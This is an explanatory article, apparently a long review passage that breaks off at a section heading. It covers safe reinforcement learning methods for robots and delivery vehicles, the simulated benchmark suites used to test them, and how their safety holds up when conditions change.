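# Testing Safe Control Methods on Driving, Moving Obstacles and Shifting Logistics Demand

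## What are safe control methods, and what does it mean to test one?

Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller learns a task by trial and error while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. The controllers steer physical or logistic systems such as cars, drones, robot arms and delivery fleets. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the controller try anything that might improve its score. This is harmless in a video game, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robot arm learning to assemble a product may damage itself, the plant or people working nearby. Safe control methods also draw on control theory, where engineers have long worked on the same problem. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes control theory as starting from a model of the system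 and giving guarantees for known operating conditions, whereas reinforcement learning starts from data and adapts more readily but lacks formal guarantees.

A policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that chooses an action based on what the controller observes. Reward is the score the policy gets for doing the task well. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a single delivery. Constraint cost is a total that the test adds to whenever the controller does something that counts as unsafe, and the cost limit is the highest total a policy is allowed.

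A delivery vehicle has two routes to the same customer. The fast route earns a reward of 10, but with probability 0.2 the vehicle passes a cyclist too closely, which counts as one unit of constraint cost. The slow route earns 6 and has no constraint cost. The operator limits the average constraint cost to 0.1 per trip, so the vehicle can take the fast route on only some of its trips. If it does so on a share *p* of them, its mean reward is 6 + 4*p* and its mean constraint cost is 0.2*p*, so the largest permitted share is one half. That policy earns a mean reward of 8 and has a mean constraint cost exactly at the limit.

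### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions open to the controller, the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), a reward *r*, one or more constraint costs *c* and a limit *d* for each. With a single constraint cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

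$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and the constraint cost at time step *t*, 𝔼 is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later events count for less. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected constraint cost stays at or below the limit. Linear programming finds the exact answer when the states are few and the probabilities known, as in the two-route problem. Driving in traffic does not meet these conditions, and the main families of methods deal with that in different ways.

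### How the main families work

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting λ times the constraint cost from the policy's reward. During training, they raise λ (the Lagrange multiplier) while the constraint cost is over the limit and lower it while the constraint cost is under. The right λ for the delivery vehicle is 20, because the expected penalty on a fast trip is then 0.2 × 20 = 4, which equals the extra reward the fast route earns over the slow one. This λ is also the rate at which mean reward increases as the limit is raised. Raising the limit by 0.01 would permit five more fast trips in every hundred and add 0.2 to the mean reward.

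Knowing the penalty is not enough to find the half-and-half policy, however. The vehicle does best to take the fast route every time when the penalty is below 20, and the slow route every time when it is above 20. At exactly 20, all mixtures of the two routes earn the same. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same difficulty in a monitoring task, where a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in a third place. No fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the robot learns a policy that meets those requirements. They therefore give the policy the current penalty as an extra input and keep updating the penalty after training, while the system runs. The delivery vehicle would then switch routes whenever the penalty crossed 20, and would keep to its limit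 over the long run, which no fixed penalty can ensure.

In training, the switching appears as oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace it to the update rule, which accumulates past violations and so responds late, letting the policy overshoot the constraint limit before the multiplier has risen enough to correct it. They added one term for the size of the current excess and another for its rate of change, which markedly reduced the oscillation on simulated robots. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a broadly recognised problem even with a single multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another update rule to damp it, with evidence from simulation only.

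Constrained policy updates limit the size of each training step instead. In Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the best-known method of this family, each update may move the policy only within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which data already collected still predict reward and constraint cost reasonably well. Within that region the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted constraint cost is within the limit. A vehicle that began on the slow route would shift towards the fast one by small steps and stop near one half. Achiam and colleagues prove that the expected constraint cost after an update exceeds the limit by no more than

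$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ sets the size of the trust region and ε is the largest difference that the new policy's choice of action makes to expected constraint cost in any one state. This is a real guarantee but a loose one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the permitted excess is about 1,400 times ε, far too much to tell an engineer what violation to expect. Stooke and colleagues also note that plain Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in an earlier benchmark comparison.

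Lagrangian methods and CPO shape the policy while it trains. A control barrier function can act on each action as the system runs. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start from a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. For the vehicle, *h* might be its distance from the cyclist minus 1.5 metres. The system stays safe if the controller always chooses an action for which

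$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha(h),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Suppose α(*h*) is simply *h* per second. With 2 metres in hand the vehicle may then close in at up to 2 metres per second, with half a metre in hand at no more than half a metre per second, and at the boundary not at all. A filter built on this condition takes whatever action the policy proposes and substitutes the nearest one that satisfies the inequality. If the proposal already satisfies it, the filter leaves it alone.

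The filter needs a model of how the state responds to actions, and brakes and steering strong enough to carry out the action it selects. Ames and colleagues show that if noise or modelling errors force a system out of its safe set, which they accept might happen, the controller drives it back. This is useful for a robot that has strayed over a line, but less so for a vehicle that has already hit a cyclist. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) lists two open problems for hard filters of this kind: cases in which no action satisfies the conditions, and deadlock, in which the system stays safe but makes no progress.

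In reachability analysis, an engineer marks the unsafe states and computes every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the system into them despite the best control. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. It treats the second aircraft as an opponent trying to get closer than that, and the first must avoid every position from which the opponent could succeed. The result covers all disturbances within the stated bounds, whereas simulation can test only some of them. However, the amount of computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables. On a grid of 100 points per variable, three variables give a million cells and six give a trillion. Researchers have found ways to break some large systems into smaller pieces, but *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) still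 describes the method as computationally demanding in high dimensions.

A shield, or safety filter, is any component that checks each proposed action while the system runs and blocks or changes the unsafe ones, so the barrier-function filter is one example. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule written in formal logic and a coarse model of the environment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their algorithm treats the two as a game against the environment and works out in advance which actions leave a safe way to continue. The shield can then give the learner a list of safe actions before each choice, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards. It has to look ahead because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. The coarse model must be conservative, meaning it allows for everything the real environment might do.

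These families overlap. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), for example, combines an adjustable penalty during training with correction of each action at run time.

### Soft and hard constraints

The limit of 0.1 in the delivery example is a soft constraint because it only has to hold on average, whereas a hard constraint must never be broken. Brunke and colleagues place probabilistic constraints, which must hold with at least a stated probability, between the two, and they classify a limit on expected constraint cost as soft. Kushwaha and Biron state that the CMDP's limit is weaker than safety at every time step, and that many algorithms that respect it do not by themselves keep a system inside its safe set.

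The half-and-half policy meets its soft constraint but still passes a cyclist too closely on one trip in ten. Over ten independent trips, the chance of at least one close pass is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a hard constraint as one that requires the constraint cost of an episode to stay within the limit with probability 1, rather than in expectation. Since one close pass has a constraint cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, only the slow route qualifies, and the mean reward falls from 8 to 6. A shield that could only choose between routes would have to rule out the fast one. If it could also slow the vehicle near a cyclist, and its model of the vehicle and the cyclist were sound, it might make the fast route safe enough to keep.

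When an episode can incur more than one unit of cost, the average can also hide rare episodes with very high costs. In a simulated car task in *Saute RL* (2022), one method had a mean constraint cost of about 1, with a cost of zero at the 90th percentile but 39 at the 99th. The middle form of constraint partly addresses this. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the system to stay in its safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. It notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply this requirement but isn't equivalent to it. For example, each close pass by the delivery vehicle adds one unit of cost, so a mean of 0.1 per trip keeps the chance of any close pass on a trip at or below 10 per cent.

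### Known randomness and a change in the rules

The vehicle cannot predict whether it will meet a cyclist on a given trip. But the 0.2 probability of meeting one is part of the problem's definition and was present throughout training, and the half-and-half policy already accounts for it. Brunke and colleagues represent this ordinary kind of uncertainty as noise drawn from a given distribution, and treat it separately from the part of the system's dynamics that the designer does not know.

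Suppose the fast route's risk doubles to 0.4, perhaps because a new cycle lane has opened. This changes the transition probabilities. The same policy, still taking the fast route half the time, now has a constraint cost of 0.2 per trip, twice its limit. Its reward remains 8, so an operator who watched only the reward would not notice the change. The best policy now takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns 7. The right price also falls from 20 to 10, because a fast trip now causes 0.4 units and a smaller charge on each unit cancels its advantage.

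Whether a condition counts as uncertainty or as change depends on what training covered. Suppose the risk of 0.2 was an average over equal numbers of dry days, with a risk of 0.1, and icy days, with a risk of 0.3, and that the vehicle cannot sense ice. Road friction is then a hidden parameter, a property that affects safety but that the policy cannot observe directly. The half-and-half policy has a constraint cost of 0.05 on dry days and 0.15 on icy days, so it meets its limit over the year. It exceeds that limit in a month when every day is icy, even though training included icy days. This difference between training conditions and later conditions is called a distribution shift. If the rules keep changing while the controller is running, the environment is non-stationary.

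Each family's safety guarantees depend on assumptions that a change in conditions can invalidate. A penalty or a constrained update reflects the transition probabilities in training. A barrier function relies on a model of motion, a reachability computation relies on a bound on the disturbances, and a shield relies on a model that includes every danger. Continued updating may help. If the vehicle kept adjusting its penalty on the road, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose, a fast trip at the new risk would raise the penalty on average three times as much as a slow trip lowered it, and the vehicle would drift to one fast trip in four, the new optimum. But their proof assumes fixed transition probabilities, and the method works only if the vehicle detects its own close passes in service. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained policies stay safe when conditions change.

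### The parts of a test

A test of a safe control method needs a task, a hazard, a source of change, a measure and a method for comparison. The task has to reward progress, because otherwise a vehicle that never leaves the depot would pass. The hazard must be defined precisely enough to count. If the hazard is passing too close, the tester has to set a distance and decide whether two close passes on one trip count once or twice. The tester also specifies which rule changes, by how much and when, and whether the controller can observe the change or train further afterwards. A test in new conditions with no further training is called a zero-shot test.

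A test must measure reward and constraint cost separately, because a combined score can hide a violation. In the example, with a penalty of 20 per unit of constraint cost and the original risk, every policy scores 6, including the one that runs at twice the limit.

A constraint cost of 0.2 after the change might mean that the method is poor or that no method could do the task safely. The only way to tell is to compare it with other policies run under the same conditions.

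| Share of trips on the fast route | Mean reward | Constraint cost at risk 0.2 | Constraint cost at risk 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Half | 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| A quarter | 7 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| None | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With the limit at 0.1, the quarter-share policy is still safe after the task changes, and it earns more reward than never taking the fast route. A method that settles on the slow route for every trip stays within the limit but gives up one unit of reward per trip. A method that keeps taking the fast route on half of trips exceeds the limit, even though it could have met it.

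## What do the standard test suites measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers usually compare safe RL methods on a test suite, a set of simulated tasks with their own rewards and constraint costs. OpenAI released the best-known early one, Safety Gym, in 2019. Its three robots (a simple point-like vehicle, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged robot called Doggo) reach goals, push a box or press buttons while avoiding hazards. By 2022 it was among the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). Safety Gym connects to the physics simulator MuJoCo through software that has not been updated since 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced that software, kept the robots and tasks, and added new ones, including running under a speed limit.

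Other groups have built suites with different aims. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) was built so that control engineers and machine-learning researchers could compare their controllers on the same problems. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends Safety Gym with more robots and with hazards that pursue them. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) runs entirely on a graphics processor, for speed.

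| Suite | Task | Hazard | Constraint cost | Difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Reach goals, push a box, press buttons | Danger zones, fragile objects, moving objects | Rises when the robot enters a zone or touches an object | Random starting layout only |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same, plus running and circling | The same, plus speed limits and walls | The same, plus one unit per step of speeding; limit of 25 per episode | Random starting layout only |
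| safe-control-gym | Balance a pole on a cart, hold or steer a drone | Leaving the permitted range of states or control inputs | Checked at every step | Optional changes to mass and pole length, noise, outside forces |
| GUARD | Reach, push, chase, defend | Danger zones, some of which follow the robot | Rises when the robot enters or touches one; limit of 0 in the experiments | Random starting layout only |
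| CRAX | Eight navigation, walking and reaching tasks | Danger zones, speed, height, forbidden foot contact | Added at each step, sometimes in proportion to the breach; limit of 25 per episode | Random starting layout only, though each task has three difficulty levels |

### A navigation task

In the CRAX task Point Goal, a small spherical robot moves around a walled arena. At the easiest level the arena contains 12 circular danger zones, which the robot can cross. At each step the policy reads the robot's distance sensors and compass and chooses an action. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and a bonus for arriving, whereupon a new goal appears at a random place. The constraint cost of a step is

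$$c_t=\sum_i c_{\text{prox}}\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d_i}{r_i}\right),$$

where *d*ᵢ is the robot's distance from the centre of zone *i*, *r*ᵢ is the radius of the zone and *c*ₚᵣₒₓ is the cost of a step at the very centre. If that cost is 1, a step halfway between edge and centre costs 0.5. Driving straight through the middle of a zone at a steady speed in 50 steps then costs about 25, which is the whole allowance for an episode of 1,000 steps.

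PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores constraint cost, cuts through the zones. Tomilin and colleagues report a mean reward of 36.6 and a mean constraint cost of 100.4 for it. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty described earlier, had a reward of 34.3 and a constraint cost of 24.9. Avoiding the zones reduces reward only slightly because there is usually a way around them. In one plotted episode, a constrained method reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for PPO.

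Completing a task safely is much harder when the robot has legs and the course has more hazards. On the harder Goal task for Doggo in Safety-Gymnasium, PPO earned a reward of 42 with a constraint cost of 123. Ji and colleagues also ran eight safe methods. All eight stayed within the cost limit of 25, seven of them with no constraint cost, but none earned a reward above 0.3, which means they made almost no progress on the task.

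The pass mark can mislead. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its mean constraint cost is below 25. On Point Goal, FOCOPS, a method that limits the size of each training step, has a cost of 25.1 and counts as unsafe, while PPO-Lagrangian has a cost of 24.9 and counts as safe. But with ten training runs per method, the uncertainty on this task is around 5 per cent of the mean, or more than one unit of cost. The gap between the two methods is only 0.2, so they are level on safety even though one passes and the other fails.

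### A velocity task

The Ant in Safety-Gymnasium is a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. At each step the policy sets the eight torques, and the faster the robot moves, the more reward it earns. The constraint cost of a step is 1 if the robot moves faster than 2.62 metres per second and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 on the total cost lets the robot exceed that speed for 2.5 per cent of a full episode.

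PPO earned a reward of about 5,900 and broke the speed limit on about 944 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian earned about 3,200 and broke it on about 5. Across the six single-robot velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues report that PPO-Lagrangian cut constraint cost by 98 per cent and reward by 45 per cent. They also write that every safe method kept within the cost limit on these tasks, but in their detailed results TRPO-Lagrangian, another penalty method, had a constraint cost of 60 with the humanoid robot, more than twice the limit.

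The hazard in this task is the robot's own speed. There are no obstacles, and exceeding the speed limit adds the same constraint cost however large the excess. A robot that stands still has a constraint cost of zero, so a policy that has barely learned to move looks safe. On the CRAX version for the humanoid, FOCOPS earned a reward of 228 with a constraint cost of 3, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443 with a cost of 12. Both count as safe. The humanoid's episode also ends when it falls, so a robot that falls in the first second has hardly any time to exceed the limit. The average reward and cost do not show whether the FOCOPS robot stood, shuffled or fell.

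The same weakness affects the summary scores. PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on 96 per cent of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty in CRAX, the best record of any method, but it had the highest reward among the safe policies on only two. It passed the hardest level of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk with four feet off the ground, but earned a reward of 0.0. Other limits are too loose to test safety. PPO, which has no safety mechanism, passed the easiest levels of two walking tasks because ordinary walking rarely breaks the rule.

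### Fixed dynamics

The standard tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, GUARD and CRAX vary starting positions but not the robot's mass, its motors or the friction of the floor. A policy can therefore learn to work only with that body on that surface. A delivery vehicle trained only on dry tarmac would score the same in such a test whether or not it could handle ice.

safe-control-gym goes some way towards closing this gap. The tester can draw the pole's length or the drone's mass from a range, add noise or a sudden jolt to the commands or the sensor readings, and push the robot with outside forces that imitate wind. Yuan and colleagues used these options on the task of balancing a pole. PPO coped better with unfamiliar pole lengths if its training had included many lengths. RAP, which trains against an opponent that disturbs its commands, withstood noisy commands but did less well when the pole's length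 changed. Controllers that start from a physical model, even an inaccurate one, seemed less sensitive to pole length than the purely learned ones.

These results concern robustness in balancing the pole. Yuan and colleagues measured constraint violations in a separate experiment, where they tried two safety mechanisms, a learned filter on PPO's actions and a control barrier function. They did not include either mechanism in the comparison under disturbance, so the published results don't show whether a safety filter still works after the pole changes, although the suite could be used to test this. The systems are also very simple, consisting of a cart on a track and a drone that moves only up and down or in a vertical plane. Even so, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that, because of these disturbances, safe-control-gym may suit research on moving policies from simulation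 to real robots better than Safety Gym does.

Such a disturbance can occur partway through an episode, but by default the suites do not permanently change the rules while a policy is in use. Researchers have modified some suites to do this (see the next section).

### Obstacles with simple behaviour

Most hazards in these suites don't move, but Safety-Gymnasium has moving objects called "gremlins" in its button-pressing tasks. GUARD has "ghosts", danger zones that move towards the robot and that the tester can make faster or more aggressive. They have no destination, and they don't brake, give way or misjudge a gap as a cyclist might.

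Even this simple pursuit increased the constraint cost of TRPO, an unconstrained algorithm. Its cost rose for every robot when Zhao and colleagues replaced eight static zones with eight ghosts and kept the cost rule the same. They conclude that safe methods are resilient to the harder hazards, since most of them had lower constraint costs relative to TRPO than before. But that ratio can fall even when a safe method does more harm. If TRPO's cost doubles from 10 to 20 while a safe method's rises from 5 to 8, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the safe method's cost has risen by 60 per cent. Only the unscaled costs of the safe methods could support the claim of resilience.

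### Constraints that hold only on average

Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX score a policy by its mean constraint cost per episode, which can hide rare episodes with very high constraint cost. Reporting the worst episodes as well would reveal them without requiring more simulation.

safe-control-gym instead checks each constraint at every step, and Yuan and colleagues report the share of time that a controller spends in violation. They include a revealing case in which the drone must follow a path that runs outside its permitted region. No controller can both follow the path exactly and obey the constraint, so the test exposes which one it gives up. A controller that learned to correct its physical model found a compromise, whereas PPO with the learned filter struggled to do so.

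GUARD also imposes a hard constraint, but does so by setting the limit on mean constraint cost to zero. Because cost cannot be negative, the mean can be zero only if almost every episode has no violations. Zhao and colleagues found that CPO and the Lagrangian methods rarely met this limit. These algorithms constrain average cost, and a policy that still explores a little will occasionally touch a hazard.

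A final average also doesn't measure harm during learning. Three of the four safe methods that Tomilin and colleagues tracked exceeded the limit on the humanoid velocity task during training, though all four satisfied it by the end. With P3O, a penalty method, the excess averaged over training was larger than the limit itself. Such violations don't matter in a simulator, but they would for a vehicle that kept learning on the road.

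### Training and testing on the same distribution

Safety-Gymnasium tests a policy on new layouts drawn from the same random generator as its training layouts. This checks that the policy has not memorised particular arenas, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle twice as many hazards or a type of hazard that was absent from training.

CRAX's difficulty levels could be used for a zero-shot test. In its walking task with danger zones on the path, for example, the largest gap between zones shrinks from 6 metres to 2 metres as difficulty rises. But in the published experiments, every policy trains on the level on which it is scored. Tomilin and colleagues also tried a curriculum that moved policies up through the levels, but each policy spent a third of its training on the hardest level before being scored there. The curriculum helped on some tasks and had no effect on Point Goal. Without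 any new software, researchers could train a policy on the easiest level, score it on the hardest, and report how much of the rise in constraint cost a policy trained on the hardest level avoids.

### The case for simple suites

Simple simulators are fast. On three tasks found in both suites, CRAX's peak speed, in simulation steps per second, was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine, although Safety-Gymnasium was faster when only a few copies of the task ran at once. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one graphics processor and estimate that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

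They used much of that speed to test how reliable such comparisons are. Retraining a method from a different random starting point can produce a noticeably different policy. With two training runs per method, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a final score extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side. It narrowed to 40 per cent with three runs and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks the first three runs agreed closely, but later runs showed that this was luck.

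Training settings also affect the results. On the box-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25 to 81 with no loss of safety, and moved it from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead. A ranking of methods may therefore mostly reflect how well each was tuned. Tomilin and colleagues found no method that was best across all tasks, and a slower simulator would have made it difficult to tell whether that was a real result or noise.

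A shared suite also makes results repeatable, but only to the extent that different implementations of the same method agree. Ji and colleagues compared three implementations of CPO on the simplest Goal task and found constraint costs of 1.10, 1.99 and 2.05 times the limit.

The strongest reason to keep simple suites is that they let a researcher trace a failure to its cause. When RAP did worse with a pole of a different length, nothing else had changed, and when TRPO's cost rose in GUARD, the only difference was that the hazards moved. In a realistic traffic simulation, a crash could result from the tyres, the sensors, another driver's behaviour or the policy, and working out which might take weeks. Brunke and colleagues argue for environments simple enough for people to adopt but realistic enough to represent meaningful robots.

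### Obstacles to real-world use

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine obstacles that separate such tasks from working systems:

- learning on the live system from few samples
- unknown or long delays in sensors, actuators or rewards
- large numbers of state variables and possible actions
- constraints that the system should never or rarely break
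- properties that the controller cannot observe, or that change over time
- rewards that combine several aims or describe them badly
- the need to choose actions quickly
- learning from old logs without the chance to experiment
- policies that operators can understand

The standard suites mainly test constraints and, for the legged robots, control with many variables. safe-control-gym adds some unobserved properties and noise. Its published list of disturbances does not include delays, which alone are a safety problem for a vehicle. At 15 metres per second, a vehicle travels 3 metres during a 0.2-second delay before it starts to brake.

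CRAX normally gives a policy readings of the robot's own state and, in the navigation tasks, direct distances to hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues supplied small camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, not even PPO, which was trained without a constraint. On the other three, every method earned less reward and had more difficulty staying within the limit. Success with direct readings is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a robot that has to detect hazards itself.

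### What higher fidelity can mean

People who call for more realistic tests may want any of four different things, and a suite can have one without the others.

Better physics means that bodies, tyres and collisions behave more as they do in reality. Zhao and colleagues criticise Safety Gym because objects there do not bounce off one another realistically. CRAX gives up some physical realism for speed, since its simulator does not yet support certain types of collision. To check the parts CRAX shares with Safety-Gymnasium, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on the Ant velocity task in both. Reward settled near 3,000 and constraint cost near 25 in each, though training in CRAX took about half as many steps. This is good evidence that the two simulators pose the same problem, but it does not show that either matches a real four-legged machine.

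Modelling the behaviour of others better means that simulated people and vehicles pursue their own aims and react to the robot. This is independent of physics, so even a perfect model of tyre grip would not make a simulated cyclist look over her shoulder.

Tests that use real data take their conditions from recorded trips, weather or orders, so rare events occur about as often as they do in life. However, a recorded road user cannot respond to a vehicle that was not there during the recording. Recorded data also matters in logistics, where SafeOR-Gym, a suite of operations problems described later, tests decisions about stock and production instead of robot control.

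Tests on real hardware include delays, wear and faulty sensors even if nobody thought to simulate them. But they allow far fewer runs than simulation, and a failure may damage something. Ji and colleagues leave transferring policies to physical robots for future work and warn that their results may not carry over to complex real applications.

Whether a tester needs realistic physics, realistic behaviour or real-world data depends on the failure being studied. For the delivery vehicle, skidding on ice is a matter of physics, and a simple track with adjustable friction would be enough to study it. Studying a close pass caused by a swerving cyclist requires a more realistic model of how cyclists behave. The share of winter days with ice on the road can only come from data.

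## Does a policy that was safe in training stay safe when its world changes?

A policy that was safe in training often does not stay safe when its world changes. In one simulated test of diabetes care, seven of eight safe RL methods met two clinical targets on the patients they had trained on, but none of those seven met either target on new patients. How much safety a policy loses depends on what changes, whether the controller receives information about the change, and whether it can adapt while it runs.

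Tests can introduce four kinds of change. An abrupt fault alters the system between episodes, as when the delivery vehicle loses a brake overnight. A hidden parameter can take a value outside the training range and keep it for a whole episode, as when a road is more slippery than any the vehicle trained on. Gradual drift, such as tyre wear, has no clear starting point. A mid-episode change, such as rain that starts halfway through a trip, forces the vehicle to continue from a speed and position it chose for a dry road.

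| Kind of change | Experiment | Is the controller told? | Does the policy train further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt fault | Robots lose and regain legs | Yes | Yes |
| New fixed hidden parameter | New diabetes patients; robots with altered mass and friction | No | No, but a shield adapts |
| Gradual drift | Disturbances whose strength varies over time | No | No |
| Change in mid-episode | A robot arm's target or camera moves during the task | No | No |

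### Robots that lose and regain their legs

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied faults that come and go over a robot's working life. They used two speed-limited tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, one for the four-legged Ant and one for HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner with one front leg and one back leg. Every million steps, they removed or restored legs (in pairs for the Ant), in the order intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The policy kept training throughout, and the speed limit never changed.

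They define the problem as a non-stationary constrained Markov decision process. Each condition τ has its own transition probabilities, reward, constraint costs and cost limits. While the robot is in condition τ, the goal is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_{\pi}^{(\tau)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \begin{cases} V_{\pi}^{(\kappa)}\ \ge\ V_{\pi_\kappa^*}^{(\kappa)}-\epsilon & \text{for every earlier condition } \kappa,\\[4pt] C_{\pi}^{(\kappa)}\ \le\ d^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier condition and the current one.}\end{cases}$$

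Here *V* is expected discounted reward, *C* is expected discounted constraint cost, *d* is the cost limit, π*ₖ is the best policy for the earlier condition κ, and ε is the loss of reward the tester will tolerate. The policy must earn high reward in the current condition, still do nearly as well as the best policy for each earlier condition, and stay within the cost limit in all of them.

This can be impossible if the controller cannot tell which condition it is in. Suppose the delivery vehicle works through a dry season, when the fast route has a risk of 0.1, and then an icy season, when the risk is 0.3. In the dry season, the best policy always takes the fast route and earns 10, and its constraint cost is exactly at the limit of 0.1. In the icy season, the vehicle can take that route on only a third of trips, and it earns 7.33. One policy can follow both rules if the vehicle can sense ice.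 Without that ability, it must limit the fast route to a third of trips all year and loses 2.67 of reward in the dry season, so no policy satisfies the definition unless ε is at least 2.67.

Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for the loss of an earlier skill during later training. Coursey and colleagues measure it as the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a condition and the start of the next. They normalise the drop by dividing it by the reward gained over training. A standard remedy is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). At the end of each stage it stores the network's weights θ* and estimates how strongly each weight influences the choice of action, a quantity *F*. Later training then carries an extra penalty of

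$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2 ,$$

so the influential weights move little and the others remain free to learn. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Coursey and colleagues propose two safe versions of EWC. Safe EWC also subtracts 5 from the reward for each unit of constraint cost. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged and gives less protection to weights that led to actions with high constraint cost. The table gives averages over five training runs and all conditions. PID-Lagrangian is the steadier penalty update of Stooke and colleagues.

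| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah total cost | HalfCheetah forgetting | Ant total cost | Ant forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 0.242 | 9,181 | 0.022 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 6,423 | 0.242 | 11,062 | 0.008 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 0.588 | 886 | 0.303 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 831 | 0.284 | 1,010 | 0.001 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 1,488 | 577 | 0.242 | 801 | 0.013 |
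| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 0.180 | 312 | 0.051 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 0.221 | 11,209 | 0.006 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that respecting constraints and avoiding forgetting are fundamentally in tension. CPO's results on HalfCheetah fit that conclusion, with 7 per cent of PPO's constraint cost but more than twice its forgetting. The penalty methods fit it poorly. PID-Lagrangian had 8 per cent of PPO's cost and exactly the same forgetting, and on the Ant PPO-Lagrangian had the lowest forgetting of any method.

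That last figure averages a large loss with two gains. When the Ant lost its front legs for the second time, PPO-Lagrangian earned 537 less than it had at the end of the first time. It earned 222 more on return to the intact body and 310 more on return to the body without back legs. PPO shows the same pattern, with a loss of 602 and gains of 211 and 148. PPO-Lagrangian therefore did slightly better than PPO in each condition, with about a ninth of the constraint cost.

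The conflict may occur only with CPO. CPO builds on TRPO, whereas the penalty methods build on PPO, and without an unconstrained TRPO run, the experiment can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the base algorithm. On HalfCheetah, CPO also used network layers four times as wide as PPO's and a learning rate about three times as high. Coursey and colleagues note that CPO learned the Ant task faster than the others, and that forgetting may be easier to avoid while a policy still has plenty of room to improve.

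Safe EWC had the lowest constraint cost on both robots, but it is unclear how much EWC contributed, because no run used the cost penalty without it. On HalfCheetah, adding EWC alone to PPO left forgetting at 0.242, and forgetting fell to 0.180 only when the cost penalty was added too.

The choice of fault also limits what the results show about safety, because losing a leg made the measured hazard rarer. A damaged robot seldom runs fast enough to break the speed limit, so PPO's total cost on HalfCheetah was 20,007 with an intact body but 903 without the front leg and 1,196 without the back leg. A tougher test would use a fault that increases the danger, as a failed brake does for the delivery vehicle. The totals rank the methods, but they do not show whether any method stayed within the cost limit of 25, because they add up the costs recorded during a visit to a condition and Coursey and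 colleagues do not state how often they recorded them.

### Forgetting a constraint

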